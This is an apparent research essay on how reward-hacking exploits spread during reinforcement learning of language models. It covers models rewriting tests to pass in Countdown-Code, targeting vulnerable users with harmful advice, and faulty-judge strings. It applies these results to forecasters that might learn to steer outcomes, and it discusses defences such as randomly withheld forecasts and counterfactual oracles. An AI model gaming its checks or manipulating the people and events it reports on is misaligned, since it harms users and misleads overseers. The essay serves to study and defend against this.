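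Many successes were not always enough for a string to take off. On easy problems none did, even one with an expected 9.4 rewarded samples per update, while on hard problems strings took off at rates as low as 1.92. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and about two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted string's reward was much further above its group's average on hard problems, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large.

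An exploit becomes more common during training only if it earns more reward than honest work. A forecaster therefore has the most to gain from steering the outcome when the question is uncertain. Steering can at most remove the whole expected Brier loss, which is 0.25 for an honest forecast of 0.5 but only 0.0475 for one of 0.95.

The first exploit to take off did not always last. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two strings. In four of these runs, the string that the model produced more often took off first, although the judge accepted the other string more often. The other string had replaced it by the end of three of those four runs. A forecaster might similarly start with slight exaggeration and move to a stronger form of steering, if it still sampled the stronger form.

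### Where the first successes come from

A higher starting rate shortens the wait for those successes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game. The model must complete a Python file by combining given numbers to reach a target, and a second file tests the result. The model can rewrite both files, so it can also change the target or make the test pass whatever the answer is. Every problem can be exploited this way, so the exploitable share is 100%.

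Even so, only two of eight untouched models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions, or roughly 190, were cheats. They were in the data because Khalifa and colleagues had kept every solution that passed the test, which is common practice.

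During the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating began to spread within 100 updates. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B was given the same examples but almost never cheated.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B and measured a cheating rate of 4.7% before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, if each update covers 32 problems with eight attempts at each, the model would cheat successfully about 12 times per update and about 1,200 times in 100 updates. That is more successes than any winning string needed in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

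A second test by Khalifa and colleagues is cleaner evidence because fine-tuning changes more than a model's tendency to cheat, and this test kept the amount of data fixed. They used 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. In all three small models, cheating rose most slowly when 5% of the examples were cheats. One model reached a cheating rate of about 80% in every case. The other two levelled off at about 19% and 40% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at 45–52% when 10% or 20% were.

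In the same way, fine-tuning a forecaster on a larger model's best-scoring forecasts could teach it to steer outcomes, if those forecasts were public before the events resolved.

Two other experiments suggest that how easily a model can discover an exploit matters. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught language-model traders what their training rivals rewarded, "but only what they readily try". In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the exploit was a hint in the prompt, and the experimenters varied how many steps the model needed to use it. The model learned more slowly when the hint took more steps to use, but it reached nearly full reward in every version.

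However, a higher starting rate does not always lead to earlier take-off. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks with two kinds of loophole. They measured take-off by "onset", the first update in which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach it. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate all changed the timing, which also varied by chance between runs with identical settings.

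These results fit Lyu and colleagues' findings. Strings that compete within one run share the same model, learning rate and problems, so the rate of rewarded samples determines which one wins. Deng and colleagues compared different models and settings, so the other factors in the take-off formula could also differ. The formula multiplies the starting rate by the learning rate and the gain, and a model that can already solve the tasks honestly gains less by cheating.

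Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few completed runs how cheating spreads. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset of cheating in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new settings, with an average error of 11.3%. When they instead used five real runs of the larger model to predict five others with the same settings, the error was 23.5%.

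A developer of a forecaster would have trouble using such a simulator, because the developer would first need runs in which models tried steering often enough to show how steering spreads. If steering were sampled only 0.02 times per run, there would be no such runs to use.

### One vulnerable user in fifty

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of rare opportunities in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated conversations in which users describe problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Another language model rated each reply from the user's point of view.

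Most users prefer sound advice, but vulnerable ones give higher ratings to replies that encourage harmful behaviour. Notes about each user's character show which users are vulnerable, for example by describing a user as dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently from the original model.

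The 2% corresponds to a small number of conversations. Williams and colleagues list 160 starting conversations per environment in each round of training. A round has 160, 1,920 or 3,840 conversations, depending on whether "environment" means the whole therapy setting, each of its 12 topics, or each topic split by type of user. About 3, 38 or 77 of them would involve vulnerable users, so ten rounds would contain between about 30 and 770. The lower figure is far below the number of successes that Lyu and colleagues measured.

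The way training data is selected partly explains this. The training uses an iterated form of KTO, a method that trains a model on examples marked good or bad. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations become good examples, the lowest-rated sixteenth become bad ones, and the rest go unused.

If training examples are chosen from all the conversations in one pool, the 2% with vulnerable users could make up almost a third of the good examples and as much as 16% of all the examples in an update. The lever rate among the episodes that train the model could therefore be eight times the share of vulnerable users.

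The model can also learn the exploit gradually, because a slightly more sympathetic reply can earn a slightly higher rating. The original model hardly ever encouraged harmful behaviour in this setting, but training can reinforce small changes long before the model produces an extreme reply. Countdown-Code doesn't allow this gradual learning, because an edit that only half-disables the test earns nothing.

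A forecaster could also learn to influence outcomes gradually, since slightly more persuasive wording may slightly raise an event's chance. But the forecaster gets feedback only on whether the event happened, and a single outcome provides very little evidence of a two-percentage-point rise in probability.

### Recognising an opportunity or meeting it often

Williams and colleagues also varied how easily the model could recognise vulnerable users, using an even mix of vulnerable and non-vulnerable users. In one version, the two types differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. A cue therefore only has to predict that the exploit will work, even if it has nothing to do with why.

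When the two types of user were hard to tell apart from the messages, the model did poorly if it could reply only once but did well if it could reply twice. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal the user's type. In this version, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

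At those rates, about four in five harmful replies go to vulnerable users when the mix is even. If only 2% of users were vulnerable, one harmful reply in 14 would go to a vulnerable user, and most of the others would lower the model's ratings. The crowdfunding forecaster needs a real lever in two-thirds of the cases where it reports 0.8. It would meet that requirement with the even mix but fall far short at 2%.

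So whether a rare exploit can increase the model's reward depends more on whether the model can recognize the exploitable episodes than on how common they are. Their frequency then determines how long the model takes to learn the exploit. The 2% result depends on notes that identify the users well, so it doesn't show that a forecaster would learn to use a lever available in only 2% of its questions if it had to guess who was reading.

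Training may not increase a model's use of an exploit that works on too few problems. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted a string posing as a system message on 30% of problems. Since it also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, using the string everywhere would have gained very little. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that use of this string would rise first, but it stayed flat.

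An exploit can spread even if the model is poor at recognising where it works, as long as using it elsewhere carries no penalty. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, a model with 135 million parameters answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point. On questions about colour, each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" earns another 0.1. Half of the prompts offer no bonus, and the model can learn to distinguish them from the rest. Ordinary training led to frequent use of "indeed" and "actually".

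This resembles persuasive wording that a forecaster could use on every question, since an extra "indeed" does no harm where it earns no bonus. A group baseline cancels the gain when forecasts share an outcome, but not here, because each answer earns its own bonus.

### Settling on a familiar strategy

Rare exploits also compete with what the model already does well. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted nine small grid games into text. In some of them, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score for doing what the designers wanted.

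Training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters raised the visible reward but not the hidden score, because the models settled on strategies that earned high reward early and never found the safer ones. Finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration and rewards for varied behaviour did not solve the problem.

In these games, the familiar strategy was often the exploit. GPT-5-mini, which was not trained on the games, used an exploit in a boat race that gives points for moving onto arrow tiles. Late in one episode, it began stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same points, even though its reasoning included a description of the repetition. Its average reward was 9.4, compared with 24.1 for another model that completed laps.

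The same tendency would work against steering in a forecaster that starts out mostly honest, as in the earlier example of a learner with three actions. But the experiment with hints suggests this protection can be temporary.

| Experiment | Exploitable share | Starting rate | Take-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson: toy predictor | All or none | Does not apply | No count of successes | Manipulates when the lever is on |
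| Lyu and colleagues: faulty judges | Varies by string | Roughly 0.3% to 4% after seeding | 234 to 804 successes | Exploited in 12 of 36 runs |
| Khalifa and colleagues: untouched models | All | Low in most models | Rare | Two of eight cheat |
| Khalifa and colleagues: after fine-tuning | All | Near zero; 4.7% in a repeat | Within 100 updates | Up to 96% cheating |
| Williams and colleagues: therapy chats | 2% of users | Near zero | About 3, 38 or 77 chances per round | Targets vulnerable users |
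| Ward and colleagues: bonus words | Half | Varies by task | Varies by task | Frequent use of bonus words |
| Deng and colleagues: coding tasks | Not varied | Varied | Depends on the settings | A higher start can mean later onset |
| Çağatan and Zhao: grid games | Not varied | Familiar from the start | Early | Safer strategy never found |

### Why an event is harder to exploit than a test

A model that disables the test in Countdown-Code gets its reward every time, but steering an event is much less reliable. In the crowdfunding example, if each forecast has its own outcome, a report of 0.8 beats an honest 0.6 in 70% of comparisons when the lever works. It still wins 60% when there is no lever, because the campaign often succeeds anyway, so the learner has to detect the lever's effect from a ten-point difference.

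If a judge accepts a string on 61% of problems and ordinary answers on 20%, the rough test for noise needs about ten samples of each to tell them apart. For the 0.8 report, it needed 850. Lyu and colleagues' model needed hundreds of successes before its use of exploits that were easy to detect rose sharply, so a forecaster with a weak lever would probably need thousands.

Most of these experiments also give the reward immediately, while a forecasting AI gets its reward a day, a month or several years after the forecast. By then the developer may have updated the model many times, and the current model may no longer write anything like the old forecast.

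*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) tests how such conditions affect learning in a simple task where only a perfect sequence of steps earns a positive reward. The experimenters inserted successful episodes at a rate of one in 1,000. Their new algorithm learned from these episodes, but standard methods needed much more frequent successes. When they added stale samples, software faults and corrupted rewards, the new algorithm still reached almost zero error within 2,000 updates, while PPO's error stayed above 10%.

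Whether rare successes teach a forecaster to steer the outcomes it predicts therefore depends partly on its training algorithm. A developer who adopts a method that better preserves rare successes would also make rare steering easier to learn.

The models' limited abilities are another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues' largest model has 27 billion parameters, and most of the others in these experiments are far smaller. A more capable forecaster might work out from a prompt who will read its output and what would persuade them. It could then start with a much higher steering rate than the 1% assumed earlier, and would need far fewer episodes to reach the same number of successes.

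## Checking a run for learned steering and lowering the lever rate

A team that runs live or deployment training can test its model for steering by hiding some forecasts until the events resolve, then comparing those outcomes with the outcomes of events whose forecasts people could read. The team can also train on the hidden forecasts, which give the model no lever on the outcome.

### Withholding forecasts at random

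The procedure has four steps:

1. The model makes its forecast, and the system stores it.
2. The system draws a random number to decide whether to show or withhold the forecast. It makes one draw per event, so all rollouts and all near-duplicate questions about that event get the same treatment.
3. The system hides each withheld forecast until it has recorded the outcome.
4. The team compares how often events happened, and how well the forecasts scored, in the two groups.

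The draw has to be random because the forecasts people ask to see may concern different events from the ones they ignore. Watching for changes over time is a poor substitute. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a standard detector of changes in data cannot distinguish those caused by a model's predictions from those with other causes.

Comparing overall event frequencies can miss the influence of published forecasts. If the forecasts make likely events more likely and unlikely events less likely, the two changes can cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test, which relies on this comparison, can detect influence but cannot rule it out when the effect varies between cases.

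Comparing Brier scores avoids this cancellation. Showing a forecast of p changes its expected loss by

(1 − 2p) × change in the event's chance.

If showing a forecast of 0.8 raises the event's chance by ten percentage points, the loss falls by 0.06. It falls by the same amount if showing a forecast of 0.2 lowers the chance by ten points. But the score comparison cannot detect whether showing a forecast of 0.5 changes the event's chance, so the team needs both comparisons.

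Gower-Winter and Krempl note that when outcomes arrive late, a team must either wait for every case to resolve or test only the resolved ones. If showing a forecast speeds up or delays the event, the cases that resolve early are not comparable between the groups.

### How many episodes the comparison needs

For events near even odds, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5% significance level requires about this many episodes in each group:

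n = 7.85 × 0.5 / d²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power. Detecting a ten-point effect takes about 390 episodes per group, twice the minimum from the earlier audit test, which had only an even chance of detecting it.

The number rises steeply if only some of the tested episodes have the lever, because the others dilute the average effect.

| Share of tested episodes with a ten-point lever | Average effect | Episodes per group |
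|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 390 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 10% | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 980,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

If the team can identify the 1% in advance and test only those episodes, it again needs 390 per group, which a run of 78,000 episodes would supply instead of 7.8 million. *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives a similar rule of thumb for online experiments in which only some users encounter the change. Analysing only those users divides the variance by roughly the inverse of their share, or about 20 if they make up 5%.

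Even a test restricted to a suspect type of question may take too long. In the earlier estimate for published forecasts, only 2% of questions about one person's words or acts had a lever. If Han and colleagues' system withheld half its forecasts, it would score about eight such questions per group per day, and the test would take more than 300 years. The team would have to narrow the test further, for example to earnings calls whose speakers are known to read the forecasts. It must choose the cases by features fixed before anyone saw a forecast, because picking the cases where readers reacted would undo the randomisation.

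Real effects can be very small. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied their test to data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but so weakly that the test detected the effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

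A hospital trial ran such a test on forecasts. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) randomised 15,965 patients and, in one group, warned physicians about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. A new trial would need about 12,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Most of the benefit went to patients with high-risk tracings, whose death rate fell by about 31%, compared with 17% overall. A team that tested only those patients would have a larger effect to detect but fewer patients to recruit from.

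Withholding half of all forecasts may deprive users of too many. If the team withholds one in ten, it needs about 2,200 episodes in total to detect a ten-point effect, compared with 780 for an even split. But it withholds about 220 forecasts instead of 390.

### Signs that the model has learned to steer

If events turn out differently when people see the forecasts, the model has a lever on them. That doesn't prove the model has learned to use it, because honest forecasts can also change events. To detect learning, the team should repeat the comparison with versions of the model saved at different points in training.

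The crowdfunding campaign succeeds half the time if nobody sees a forecast. The table shows how the scores change as the model moves from ignoring its influence to exploiting it, assuming it doesn't know which forecasts the system will withhold.

| Report | Chance of success if shown | Loss if shown | Loss if withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
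| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A model that learns to steer gets better scores on shown forecasts and worse scores on withheld ones. If it were becoming a better forecaster, its scores would usually improve on both. A small gap is compatible with honesty, since an honest report of 0.6 is accurate once people have read it and may be less accurate if it is withheld.

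An overconfident model that reports 0.8 would produce the same row of the table. The team can tell overconfidence from steering by looking at questions without a lever, where an overconfident model also exaggerates but a model that recognises levers does not. The team can also repeat the earlier test of telling the model whether anyone will read the forecast. If people will read it, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is a reasonable allowance for their reaction, but a rise to 0.8 suggests steering.

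Changes in wording are harder to interpret. On questions that readers can affect, explanations might begin to urge readers to act or to present the outcome as settled. The team can mix explanations from early and late versions of the model and ask raters who don't know which is which to mark such passages. But more directive wording could also come from training the model to write clearly. A stronger test is to show readers the same forecast with either an early or a late explanation, chosen at random, and check whether the late explanations change more outcomes.

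### Updating only on withheld forecasts

If the comparison reveals a lever, the team can keep publishing most forecasts but train only on the ones it randomly withheld. No reader can have acted on a withheld forecast, so the lever rate among rewarded episodes is zero, even on questions where published forecasts strongly influence the outcome, and the team doesn't have to find the levers first.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. The system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated process rewards the oracle only for these hidden answers, once the outcome is known. With a proper scoring rule, the oracle's best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. They call this a counterfactual oracle because most of its answers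 describe a situation that doesn't arise.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar design starting from ordinary machine learning. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends waiting until the model has given its output, then randomly picking a subset of cases to train on. If the model can't predict which cases will be picked, there can't be "any noticeable difference between the training and test data". Christiano was mainly concerned with tasks that people have to label by hand, and he expected less demanding methods to be enough in most cases.

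Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connects the two proposals. It adds that the output must stay isolated until the correct answer is fixed, but people may see the question.

The late random choice makes this method more protective than training on resolved questions. A model might steer only on live questions, but it can't predict which of those forecasts the system will withhold, so exaggerating raises its loss on the withheld ones. If the model reports 0.8 for the campaign, its average loss on withheld forecasts is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a report of 0.5. Training therefore discourages exaggerated numbers but not persuasive wording, which doesn't affect the loss when nobody reads it. A model that already writes persuasively may continue to do so.

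#### What it costs

The first drawback is that the forecasts predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to be accurate.

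Sometimes users want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk should ideally prove wrong because people acted on it. It also proposes a variant that erases forecasts only inside the world model the AI uses for planning. Users would then lose no forecasts, but current language-model forecasters have no separate planning model that developers could edit this way.

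The second drawback is less training data. If Han and colleagues' system published 90% of its forecasts, an eight-day run would have about 1,030 forecasts to train on instead of 10,300. The developer could add resolved questions, which also have no event levers.

The third drawback is the harm to people whose forecasts the system withholds. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) work out how many patients should go without a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. Patients without a score receive ordinary care, which is less accurate at identifying who should take it. But if too few patients go without a score, the next version of the score will be less accurate for everyone.

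Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main estimate is that, for 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best number to leave without scores is 10,271, or about 2.6%. Under one common assumption about how accuracy improves with data, this number grows with the square root of the population, so it only doubles when the population quadruples. They argue that withholding scores can be the more ethical choice, because the alternatives make the score less accurate for the whole population.

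### How updating on withheld forecasts can fail

#### Other forecasts are still public

Suppose two companies train similar models, and each independently withholds 1% of its forecasts at random. Both companies' forecasts are withheld on only 1 in 10,000 questions. In 99% of the first company's training episodes, readers still see the second company's forecast.

That forecast may be a close substitute. Spiro calls the three leading models in the study "a single oracle with noise" because their errors were far more correlated than those of human forecasters, which typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In the crowdfunding example, two such models would settle at about 0.6, each correctly predicting the effect of the other's forecast, rather than at 0.5, the chance of success without any forecasts.

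The example doesn't fully support a comment on Wei Dai's post, which argues that oracles in this position would learn from each other and eventually make manipulative predictions. The first model's hidden forecast still has no effect on the event, so a policy gradient doesn't push it from 0.6 to 1. For steering to emerge, the learner would have to attribute the effect of the other model's report to its own, as Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners did with the effects of their own earlier moves. A model might also reason that a similar model will report whatever it reports.

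The same problem can arise within one company. If it publishes one of four rollouts and trains on the other three, the published rollout may have changed the outcome against which the other three are scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. A company should hide all its forecasts on an event together. Hiding competitors' forecasts as well would require companies to agree to use the same random draw.

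#### Withheld forecasts leak

If a hospital's staff can see 1% of the supposedly withheld scores, and 8% of scores have a lever, λ is 0.08% instead of zero. With two million scored forecasts and the attempt and success rates assumed earlier, we would expect eight rewarded steering samples, compared with 800 if staff saw every score. Eight is far below the 234 successes that preceded the earliest take-off in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

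That calculation assumes accidental leaks. An agent that can send email could also leak its own forecast, and training could reinforce that.

#### Shown and withheld cases differ

If staff insist on seeing the scores of the sickest patients, the model will train mostly on healthier ones, and its forecasts for the sickest could be wrong without anyone noticing. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that a developer can't replace the withheld group with patients who had a score but received no treatment, because the score may have influenced who was treated.

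The draw that decides which forecasts to withhold should be unpredictable, because otherwise the model can behave differently in the two groups. If the system withheld forecasts only at weekends, the model could forecast honestly then and steer outcomes on weekdays without losing any reward. To check for this, the team can train a separate classifier to guess from the prompt whether the system will withhold the forecast. The classifier should do no better than chance.

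People may also treat a case differently because its forecast is missing. A nurse who sees a blank where the score should be might check that patient more often. The outcome would then differ from what it would have been if the hospital had no forecasting system, although the model's number couldn't have influenced it.

Even a perfect draw controls only what training rewards. Wei Dai notes in a post that training may not produce a model that cares only about its loss on the current episode.

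### Other ways to lower the lever rate

Dropping the question types with the most levers is simple, and in the earlier estimate for published forecasts it cut λ from 0.16% to about 0.06%. However, the model then gets no practice on those questions, and they may be the ones users most want forecast, as when a hospital buys readmission forecasts.

Giving the agent read-only tools removes the levers that come from posting messages, sending email or placing trades, but it also stops the agent from contacting a source to clarify a fact. If people act on the published forecast, the agent can still influence the outcome through the forecast itself.

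Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting an oracle to a short list of permitted answers. A forecasting company could similarly publish only the probability. The AI could then no longer use persuasive explanations as a lever, but users would find the forecast harder to check, and the probability could still influence the campaign's backers.

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible response to the forecast, such as a patient's chance of readmission with and without a follow-up visit. Boeken and colleagues show that the right answer then doesn't depend on the forecast, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. But an ordinary scoring rule still rewards the forecaster for steering people towards the response whose result is easiest to predict.

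Hudson removes that reward by making forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the others' average, so making the outcome easier for everyone to predict helps none of them. A group baseline has much the same effect when rollouts share an outcome.

In the earlier example with two actions, a lone forecaster gained by giving the better action a 20% chance of success instead of its true 50%. Now suppose a second forecaster honestly reports 50%, and the decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action. The decision-maker then still takes the better action. The first forecaster's expected log score is −0.92 and the second's is −0.69, so the false report lowers the first forecaster's expected score by 0.22.

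In Hudson's toy experiments, competition kept forecasts accurate for every action, including those not taken. It also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. The most effective version had the network compete against a slightly different prediction of its own, which worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

The method needs at least two forecasts for every possible action, and the experiments had only eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson's proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters never do. The decision-maker must also commit to a rule for handling disagreements, and may be reluctant to follow the most optimistic forecast when another contradicts it.
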